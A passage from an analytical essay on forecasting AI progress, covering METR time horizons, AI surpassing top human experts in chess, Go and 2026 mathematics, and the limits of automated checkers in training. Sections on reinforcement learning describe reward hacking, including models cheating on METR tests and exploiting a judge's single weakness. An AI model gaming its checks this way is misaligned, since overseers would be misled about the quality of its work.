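Optimistic predictions have also been wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Marcus noted that AI had not replaced a single radiologist by 2022. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting*. The best models may meet that standard in mathematics, but they are unlikely to meet it in most disciplines on time, given METR's November findings on their research judgement.

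*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI automate all programming and then surpass humans at everything during 2027. Its co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, so it is fair to score the scenario's pace, if not every event. When the authors scored it, they found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed in 2025. They had lengthened their timelines during that year, but in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a leading company would value above all its human software engineers.

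Surveys are a better test than famous cases, which people remember because they were so wrong. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people with expertise or strong forecasting records made predictions in 2022 on questions that resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a later group of 421 people who tended to expect rapid progress. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares this group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

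| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

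Even people who expected very fast progress guessed too low on three of these six measures and about right on a fourth. They guessed too high on the other two, which were a test that developers had openly competed over and how much the public would care.

### The time-horizon trend up to early 2026

METR's time horizons have been the most closely watched evidence against a wall, but their estimated growth rate depends on which tasks and years are included. On METR's original tasks, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports how these changes affected the trend since 2024, and *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports how they affected the trend since 2023.

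| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the apparent speed-up came from revised estimates for existing models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. The lengths of the long tasks were also the least certain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In March, it corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

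Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made her forecast during these revisions. On 14 January 2026 she predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours, and in February Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours. By 5 March she was calling her forecast much too conservative, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

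The estimate of twelve hours had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its lower end was close to the central estimate for the previous model. Cotra relied more on the results for individual tasks than on this estimate. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. She now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure of about 40 hours is well above her January median and well below her March guess. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks again, but it suggests that she was right to raise her forecast but raised it too much.

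### Would a slowdown show on the charts?

Both "AI is hitting a wall" and "AI is improving exponentially" are claims about how large one improvement is compared with another. To check them, researchers would need a scale with equal units, like a thermometer's, but no such scale exists for AI ability. Tests can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

The time horizon rose from five hours with Opus 4.5 to twelve with Opus 4.6, which was released within three months. If ability were proportional to hours, that one new version would have brought more progress than the whole history of AI before it. Measured in doublings, the step was about 1.3, compared with more than eight between a one-minute horizon and a five-hour one. Doublings seem the more sensible measure, but they turn an exponential curve into a straight line. One plausible reason to prefer them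 is that the time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty, in which case steady gains in ability would produce time horizons that grow exponentially. Employers pay by the hour, however, so hours may still be the better guide to what AI is worth.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar problem, because its scale depends on the assumption that test scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. On that curve, going from 50% to 73% on a test counts for as much as going from 88% to 95%. A different curve could fit the scores about as well but size these gains differently. The index also depends on which tests it includes. Around 2024, test designers introduced many hard problems in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which separate reasoning models from one another especially sharply. METR's longer tasks may do the same. Both measures could therefore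 show an acceleration in 2024 partly because the tests changed, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

A complete stop, in which new models could do nothing that old ones couldn't, would still appear as a flat line on any scale, provided the tests were hard enough to leave room for improvement. Most predictions of a wall since 2022 have been of a slowdown, which is much harder to establish.

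Forecasts about specific tasks avoid much of this problem. In January Cotra also listed ten achievements, five that she thought were about 80% likely by the end of 2026 and five about 20% likely. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and found that AI was reaching them 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Several systems had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and one had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. She was unsure whether an AI could organise a birthday party for twenty children by itself, and she thought a wedding for a hundred guests was clearly out of reach. Cotra cautions that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which favours AI.

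### How much should the failures count against the next prediction?

Predictions of a wall can fail repeatedly even when a real one is coming. Someone who predicted every year from 1930 that aircraft were about to stop getting faster would have been wrong for about thirty years before being right.

A simple calculation suggests that the record so far lowers the chance of a general stall considerably but leaves it far from zero. Suppose we start out knowing nothing about the yearly chance of a stall, and so treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n years without a stall, the chance of one within the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). With no record at all, the chance of a stall within five years is 5/6, or 83%. After the five years from 2022 to 2026, it is 5/11, or 45%. If we count from 2012, when deep learning took off, the record is about fifteen years long and the chance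 is 5/21, or 24%. None of these figures is a serious forecast, because the starting assumption is arbitrary and the formula ignores how long companies can keep increasing their spending.

There are also fewer separate failures than there seem to be, because Marcus in 2022, the reports of 2024 and much of the gloom about GPT-5 all relied on the idea that bigger pretraining runs were ceasing to bring worthwhile gains. When the gains did shrink, developers found another source of improvement. That is a good reason to doubt the next argument that AI will stall because one ingredient is running short, unless there is also a reason why nothing can replace that ingredient. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could stall at some abilities while improving at others. Marcus's point about reliability, Newman's about background knowledge and Greenblatt's about judgement have all held up for several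 years, or at least several generations of models, in which AI improved quickly at almost everything that developers could test.

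## Is it harder for AI to improve at the top of the human skill range?

If AI gets stuck at some kinds of work while it improves at others, the best work in each profession is a likely place, because there is so little of it to learn from. The argument has four steps:

1. In pretraining, a model learns by imitating what people have written or done.
2. The best people in a field are few, so they leave few examples.
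3. A model therefore has the least to learn from at the level where it most needs new lessons.
4. Few people can judge work at that level, so developers cannot easily make up for the missing examples by paying people to grade the model's own attempts.

Suppose a profession has a million practitioners whose skill follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes people's heights. The table shows how many of them are above each skill level, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread around an average).

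| Standard deviations above the mean | Practitioners above that level | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | about 158,700 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | about 22,750 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | about 1,350 | 1 in 741 |
| 4 | about 32 | 1 in 31,600 |

Moving from one standard deviation above the mean to two cuts the number of people above that level by a factor of seven, while moving from three to four cuts it by a factor of 43. Even if each of the top 32 people in a million left behind ten times as much work as anyone else, their share of the total would be only about 0.03%. So learning exactly what sets them apart would hardly lower a model's average prediction error.

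The shortage is less severe than the count of people suggests, though. People copy, teach and discuss the best work far more than ordinary work, and a developer who can identify it can train the model on it more often. In many activities, judging work is also easier than producing it. For example, a spectator who would lose to either player in a chess game can still see who won. The fourth step holds only where recognising excellent work takes about as much skill as producing it.

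### Can a model outperform the people it imitates?

A model that imitates many people can become better than all of them, provided they make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models on games from Lichess, a free chess website, and limited each model to players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained only the moves and results as text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 played at a level of about 1500, which put the 1000 model well over 400 points above the best players it learned from.

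The improvement comes from how the model chooses its moves. A language model gives every possible next move a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how closely its choices follow those probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move, including blunders, as often as its teachers did. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a model can never outperform its best teacher. Lower temperatures make the model pick the most likely move more often, because each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/τ), where τ is the temperature.

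Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and 10% choose each of six bad moves. At temperature 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and at 0.25, 98% of the time. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players the model learned from. But if 40% find the best move and 50% fall into the same trap, lowering the temperature makes the model fall into the trap more often.

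In the experiment, voting raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in a few critical positions. Even with voting, the third model did not surpass the players it learned from, who were rated up to 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random mistakes. They found that moves in common positions varied less in the games that included stronger players.

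This is a serious problem for pooling at the top of a profession, because the best people have already eliminated most of their random errors, and their remaining errors may come from things none of them understands. Zhang and colleagues say that their result shows only the removal of errors. It is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could devise.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that pooling can let a model outperform all its teachers if each is reliable in a different area and guesses elsewhere. For many jobs, this could matter more than correcting slips. A doctor who knew the heart as well as a cardiologist and the skin as well as a dermatologist would be better than either at treating a patient with both kinds of illness, even if some specialist already knew everything the doctor did.

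### Practice without human examples

In self-play, a program improves by playing against copies of itself, so it needs no human examples. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong program for the board game Go, began by imitating human games. According to Sixth Tone, it first beat a professional in 2015 and defeated Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in 2017. Five months later, DeepMind presented a version that had trained only by self-play. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that this version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke Jie.

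DeepMind then used the same approach for AlphaZero, which also learned chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts AlphaZero's 2017 rating just below 3500, while the record human rating was 2882. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player with a lead of about 600 points should take 97% of the points in a match. The comparison is rough, because programs and people mostly earn their ratings against different opponents, but the gap is far too large to be measurement error.

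Self-play works because the opponent improves along with the learner, which keeps the games at a useful level of difficulty, and because the rules determine who has won. Nobody has to play better than the program to teach or grade it.

In chess and Go, both players can see the whole board, but similar methods also work in games with hidden information. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the video game StarCraft II in a league of programs, some of which were trained to find weaknesses in the others. Fortune (2019) reports that the system played the equivalent of 200 human years of games in 44 days of training.

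*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a survey of five kinds of skill, describes a method for learning poker in which a program repeatedly goes through the possible plays, each time working out how much better it would have done with a different choice. In 2015, a program called Cepheus used a version of this method to become unbeatable at a two-player form of Texas hold 'em, learning to bluff in the process. Four years later, another program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables, where no simple theory of optimal play applies.

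All of this depends on a fast and accurate simulator. AlphaStar could fit 200 years of StarCraft into six weeks because StarCraft is a computer program. A real hospital can't be sped up that way, and a model trained in a simulated one would learn only what the designers had thought to include.

### How long has AI taken to cross the human range?

Even where AI can surpass the best people, it might take a long time. Forecasters disagree about how large the gap is between ordinary ability and the best. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, that this gap is tiny. An average person is far closer to Einstein than a mouse is to a chimpanzee, whether measured by the number of neurons or the amount of evolution separating them. If he is right, AI should pass Einstein soon after it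 reaches the level of an average person.

AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence for forecasting AI, has studied this question by estimating how long AI took to improve at particular activities. The table gives its estimates and one for poker from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

| Activity | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the best human rating (2006) | 49 |
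| English draughts | Beginner (about 1956) | About level with the world champion (1994) | 38 |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Best player in the world (2017) | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional level | 21 |
| Limit hold 'em poker | Better than average (1997) | Unbeatable (2015) | 18 |
| Spotting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert | Expert | 10 |
| Naming objects in photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person (2012) | Trained person (2015) | 3 |

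The bottom and top of the human range are defined differently for each activity, so this shouldn't be read as a ranking of difficulty. In chess, the range runs from a beginner to the best of many millions of players, some of whom have trained since childhood. ImageNet is a test in which a program sorts photographs into a thousand categories, and nobody does this for a living. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its untrained level from five people, whose median accuracy was 81% when they had five guesses per picture. Its trained level came from one person who had practised on a few hundred pictures and got 94.9% right. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how well a talented and highly trained person could do.

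*AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% as average human performance. By that measure, AI reached only the average in 2015 and became superhuman in 2017, when its error rate had fallen to half the human one. The three years in the table are therefore the time AI took to go from the level of novices to that of someone with a little practice. In chess, that might be the gap between a beginner and a keen member of a school club.

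The date when AI reaches the top of the human range can also depend on a single person. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* puts the end of the crossing in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew with cancer. Chinook never beat Tinsley, who was far better than his closest rival. Without him, Chinook would have been the best player in the world, perhaps some years earlier.

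In chess, the gap between the best human and an average player is about twice the gap between an average player and a beginner. AI Impacts quotes ratings of about 800 for a beginner, 1500 for an average player and 2200 for a professional. The best human rating is 2882. Chess programs gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006. At that pace, they would have taken 16 years to get from beginner to average and another 32 to reach the best human rating.

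So AI could quite possibly spend a long time being better than most practitioners but worse than the best. But chess programs did not slow down as they approached the top. From 2006 to 2020, when they were already better than any human, they gained about 47 points a year. The upper part of the chess range took longer because it spanned more points, and each point was no harder to gain than the ones before. The first rate is only approximate because the starting figure for 1957 comes from an unsourced graph in a book.

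The number of years AI takes to cross the human range also depends on methods and effort. Go programs took decades to beat a single professional in a fair game, then two more years to beat the best player in the world. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives 21 years for StarCraft, which the leading AI laboratories ignored for most of that time. None of the long periods in the table is good evidence that a shortage of expert examples slowed progress. The chess and draughts programs of the last century mainly searched through possible moves and did not learn by imitating masters, so their progress depended on faster computers and better search methods.

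AI Impacts has less evidence from outside games. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. Such gaps are evidence against Yudkowsky's view that the human range is narrow. But AI Impacts warns that they are weak evidence about how hard it is to build a better machine. Harmful mutations alone would make some people less able than others, just as removing random parts makes an engine run worse, and how much worse it runs doesn't show how much work it would take to improve a good engine.

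Watson, IBM's program for the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, made the quickest advance listed on AI Impacts' page. It took two or three years to get from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best. AI Impacts guesses that going from beginner to champion would have taken at least a decade.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics tests the argument from scarce examples more directly, because an unsolved problem has no human solution to copy. AI had only just reached the level of gifted teenagers in the summer of 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes, however, that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. When Epoch AI later asked the mathematician Daniel Litt for the hardest problem AI could solve, he called an Olympiad gold medal "a pretty good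 baseline" for what to expect.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of much harder, research-level problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. They know the answers, but a model can't look them up. The best model solved about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The Chinese technology writer henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that it also solved the last problem in the set that no earlier model had solved.

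By then AI was also solving problems that no human had solved. Fortune (2026) reports that in July an Anthropic model settled the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, and that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. OpenAI estimated that customers would pay about $2,000 for the text the model generated to find all ten solutions, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

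AI's successes might still have been limited to an unusually easy part of mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) observed that summer that AI's greatest mathematical successes were answers to questions posed by one man, Paul Erdős, and that mathematicians were trying to work out what made his problems different. OpenAI's next release made that explanation much less plausible. On 6 October the company published papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Ninety were among the 500 that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing on OpenAI's premium service.

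Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which are single cases that prove a general statement false. A computer can sometimes find one by trying very many cases, so a long list of counterexamples might have reflected extensive searching more than skill. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, found a similar share for the 300 open problems that papers mention most, where counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results from the past decade.

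djbinder also counted that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems within six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The most famous of them, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, fell on 20 November to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's internal models. It was 16 months after the Olympiad.

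AI still fails at most open problems: the 372 results are about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave its model. But no human mathematician could have solved 372 open problems in a lifetime, let alone across so many fields. AI is now better at finding proofs than the best people alive, even though their work is as scarce as the argument assumes.

AI seems to have got past the shortage partly because a model needs only a few examples of an advanced technique. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. He used it in a paper with a colleague, and another mathematician extended it in a second paper. Only a handful of people had ever used the trick, but OpenAI's model used it, along with both papers, to solve two problems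 that Sauer considers as far apart as they could be, which left him "stunned".

Combining techniques also produced one of the strongest results in the release. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the zeta function has no zeros in a particular region, and before October mathematicians could rule out zeros in only a narrow sliver of it. OpenAI's model ruled them out in a quarter of the strip where they might lie. Leech and colleagues report that the model's paper describes the contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This looks like the second kind of pooling, in which a model combines what different specialists know. It went further than the chess models did, because the result was new to all the specialists.

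Other proofs used a different approach from the one people had tried. One problem is whether an algorithm could tell if any given equation of a certain type has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had hoped to settle this by using a particular kind of formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, but nobody had found such a formula. The model found a proof that doesn't need one.

A shortage of graders could still have held mathematics back. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, describes how 30 mathematicians met at Harvard University to mark AI's answers to ten research problems. At least one of four AI systems gave a passing answer on seven of them. At three mathematicians per problem, OpenAI's 372 results would have needed more than 1,100 mathematicians. But 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer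 can check every step. A person then only has to check that the formal statement matches the intended result. For the result on the zeta function, the paper is 199 pages long and the formal statement is nine lines. For the Riemann hypothesis, Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports a four-page announcement and a Lean archive of 17 million lines, too long for any human referee to read.

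Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test made up of 68 significant Erdős problems, all unsolved in August 2026. The problems are stated in Lean, so a computer can check an answer that no person has produced.

### What remains for the best mathematicians?

Finding proofs is only part of a mathematician's job. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, argues that mathematics exists to produce understanding and that theorems are a by-product. The best work may also leave little written record. Bessis never wrote down the theorem he considers his best, which survives as a remark on the last slide of a conference talk. The proof of his second-best takes a few pages once the preliminary ideas are in place, and he never submitted the paper to a journal. A model could read that proof but would find little record of how Bessis arrived at the right preliminary ideas.

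In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the 372 papers if they first understood them. That leaves an important role for people, at least for now, though he adds that people could also choose to let AI understand and apply the ideas. It is harder to test whether AI would do this as well as the best mathematicians than to test whether a proof is correct. In November, METR found that its staff could use none of the tests that models designed, which suggests that AI is still weaker at deciding what is worth doing. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance people gave the model on the rest.

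Results in mathematics don't automatically carry over even to programming, where computers can also check the work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch AI's index of ability by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The difference is small, but it shows that the best model at mathematics isn't necessarily the best at programming.

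### Medicine, strategy, law, writing and management

In most professions it is much harder to tell whether AI has reached the top, because they have no equivalent of chess ratings or lists of famous unsolved problems. Medicine comes closest to the pattern of the earlier examples. When researchers assess photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, they usually combine the opinions of several specialists and treat the result as the correct answer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares both individual specialists and automated systems against these combined answers. The systems started just below the specialists and took around ten years to match them.

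A model that learns from the panel's combined answers could become better than each specialist on it, for the same reason that the chess models surpassed their teachers. But a test marked against the panel's answers can't show that a model is better than the panel. If the model detects an early sign of disease that all the specialists miss, the test counts its correct answer as an error. To measure skill beyond the panel's level, researchers need to know what happened afterward, such as which patients later lost their sight.

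Poker and StarCraft show that AI can master deception, incomplete information and opponents who adapt, all of which matter in business, politics and war. But those games have fixed rules, and a program can play millions of rounds against itself. A company considering a merger faces rules that may change, competitors whose possible moves no one has listed, and a decision it will make only once. Self-play could help a company with an auction or price war that it can simulate well, but would be less useful for choosing which business to enter.

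Law contains both kinds of work. Pooling suits contract review because different lawyers miss different problems. A model that notices every problem at least one of a hundred lawyers would notice is better at reviewing the contract than any of the hundred. In court, a great advocate has to persuade a particular judge or jury, and other lawyers may disagree for years about whether an unusual line of argument was brilliant or lucky.

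For writing, pooling might even be harmful. Choosing the most popular move improves chess play because good players tend to agree on the best move, but good novelists don't agree on the best next sentence, and an outstanding one may be one that hardly any other writer would have chosen. A model that picks the most likely words would avoid spelling mistakes but also lose much of what makes the best prose distinctive. Developers can correct for this if they have readers who recognise excellent prose, but such readers are few and often disagree.

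Management may fit the original argument best. Managers often make their most valuable decisions in conversation and leave no record of their reasoning. The results arrive years later and depend on the market and luck, so it is difficult even to identify the 32 best managers in a million. AI Impacts had the impression that the best people in sales, entrepreneurship and writing are many times better than mediocre ones, as in science, but it had seen no data on this.

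Even if AI stopped improving near the top of the human range, most practitioners would still be at risk of being replaced. In the bell-curve example, a model stuck at one standard deviation above the mean would outperform 84% of the profession. One stuck at two standard deviations would outperform almost 98%, or all but 22,750 people in a million. In management or literature, a shortage of expert data could keep those people ahead of AI for a long time. The shortage could protect most people's jobs only if it stopped AI near the average, but examples of average work are plentiful.

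## What happens in work where results cannot be checked quickly?

AI overtook the best mathematicians partly because a computer can check a proof, but no computer can check whether a laboratory has chosen the right research programme or whether a country's new pension law will work. If AI needs quick checks to improve, it could stop improving at this kind of work while still getting better at mathematics and programming.

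### How reinforcement learning uses a checker

Reinforcement learning on a verifiable task repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a task, such as a mathematics problem, and makes several attempts at it, perhaps 16.
2. A checker scores every attempt. For tasks with a known answer, *Writing-Zero* (2025) gives a simple rule: 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the correct one, and −1 if it isn't.
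3. An automatic procedure adjusts the model so that the choices it made in high-scoring attempts become slightly more likely, and those it made in low-scoring attempts slightly less likely.
4. The model moves on to another task.

Common versions of the method compare the attempts with one another, so the model learns nothing from a task if all 16 get the same score. The checker only has to tell better attempts from worse ones and never shows the model how to do the task, so this kind of training can take a model beyond its human examples. But the model learns whatever the checker rewards, even when the checker is wrong.

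Building a good checker takes work even when the whole task happens on a computer. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes training for models that operate software through its windows and menus. Each task comes with a checker, a small program that must score the computer's starting state 0 and an example of the finished state 1. A checker can meet that condition and still be wrong, for instance by rejecting a correct result that looks different from the example, so a second stage looks for such faults and repairs them. Writing these tasks by hand is expensive, so *UI-Mate* automates both the writing and the repair.

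Outside software, checking results can be far slower and more expensive. Suppose an expert charges $100 to read and score a research plan. A million scored attempts would cost $100 million, while a computer can run a million short tests for very little. If the only real test of a plan is to carry it out, each score may take years.

A quick, inexpensive checker may be easy to fool. A model can then learn to get high scores without doing the work well, which is called reward hacking. This happens even in programming. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

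An AI can also pass a test without cheating and still produce work that isn't good enough. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted changes that human developers had already made to open-source programs, and METR ran the developers' own tests on the results. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically.

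### How much does a poor judge cost?

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, their quality follows a bell curve, and a judge picks the one that seems best. If the judge is perfect, the chosen attempt is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation, the chosen attempt's score is still about 2.5 standard deviations above the average score. But much of that lead is error, so the attempt's true quality is on average only 0.5 × 2.5, or about 1.25, standard deviations above the mean.

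The table adds a third judge, which scores every attempt accurately except for the one in 1,000 that contains a trick. Attempts with the trick always get the top score, although the work is only average. Each figure is the average true quality of the chosen attempt, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Attempts | Perfect judge | Judge with a correlation of 0.5 | Judge with one weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
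| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

The inaccurate judge still helps, but it has to choose from about two million attempts to find one as good as the perfect judge finds among 100. The judge with one weakness looks almost perfect when choosing from ten attempts but is useless with 10,000, because at least one of them almost certainly contains the trick that fools it. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it trains the model to repeat whatever scored well. Even if a judge agrees with experts about ordinary work, developers therefore can't assume it will still agree with them after a model has trained on its scores.

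### Research, management, policy and investment

Slow or unreliable checks affect some of the most valuable work that people do:

- **Choosing a research direction.** The results take months or years, and nobody finds out what the rejected directions would have produced.
- **Management.** A company reorganises while its market, staff and competitors are also changing, so next year's profit is weak evidence about whether the reorganisation was a good idea.
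- **Policy.** A country may reform its pensions once in a generation, and many of the effects arrive after the government that chose them has left office.
- **Long-term investment.** Returns are easy to measure but depend heavily on luck. Suppose a fund manager's skill adds two percentage points a year, while luck typically moves the result by ten points in either direction. Over n years, the typical effect of luck on the average return shrinks to 10/√n points, so it takes about 100 years of results to tell the skill from luck with the usual 95% confidence.

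People in these jobs also learn from slow and noisy results, and AI would only have to match their judgement to replace them. The lack of quick checks is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that AI will surpass people at this work than to doubt that it will match them. But matching them could still be difficult if people learn much more from each experience than a model does.

### What METR found in November 2026

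In METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on work that can be checked quickly and work that cannot. Progress on the checkable work had not slowed. Time horizons on it doubled every 3.6 months, or grew tenfold a year, compared with every four months, or eightfold a year, on METR's original chart.

Faisal notes that most of the human times behind these figures are estimates. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise METR's time horizons by 28% to 47%, but could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger testers. If METR had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and progress would have been faster than METR's chart shows.

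METR chose judgement tasks that matter for automating AI research. Its staff found no use for any of the tests that models designed. But Faisal and Newsroom America both report that METR considers newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Neither article explains where the bar is. Both findings can be true if a design can be acceptable in principle without being good enough for METR to want to run it.

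Models also trailed people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that understanding why will take much more research. METR's Matt Putz said that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and that he expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

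The results fit the idea that AI improves more slowly at work that can't be checked quickly, but they don't prove it, partly because there were only a few judgement tasks. Some of the models' shortfall may also come from missing background knowledge, since a skilled researcher who had never worked at METR might also have trouble designing a test that its staff would want. And the models improved from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in one year, which is hard to reconcile with a complete halt in progress.

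### Can a written rubric replace a checker?

Developers can break a judgement into smaller questions that are easier to answer. A rubric for a letter of advice to a tenant might ask whether it cites the right law, gives the right deadline and warns about the cost of going to court. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) turns the answers into a training score. If the weights add up to 1, the score is

r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

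where each c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the weight of that criterion. With weights of 0.5 for the law, 0.3 for the deadline and 0.2 for the warning, a letter that gets only the deadline wrong scores 0.7. An ordinary checker is the special case in which there is one criterion with a weight of 1.

Rubrics have improved training in at least some experiments. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes an experiment that used a checker for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either alone. Other researchers used rubrics in mathematics to penalise solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning, which a simple checker would have accepted.

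With millions of attempts to grade, another model has to apply the rubric. Scale Labs used one for MoReBench, a test of moral reasoning, to decide separately whether an answer met each criterion. The model it chose, partly for its low cost, scored 76% on a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to the two possible verdicts. If its mistakes are random, many of them cancel out over a long rubric, but systematic mistakes remain, and a model in training would learn to exploit them.

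A rubric also covers only what its author thought of. A grader using a rubric for business strategies can check that a plan discusses competitors, cash and staff, but not whether it will work. Rubrics are therefore more promising for routine legal, medical and office work, where experts largely agree on what a good answer contains, than for decisions experts disagree about.

### Can models learn to judge?

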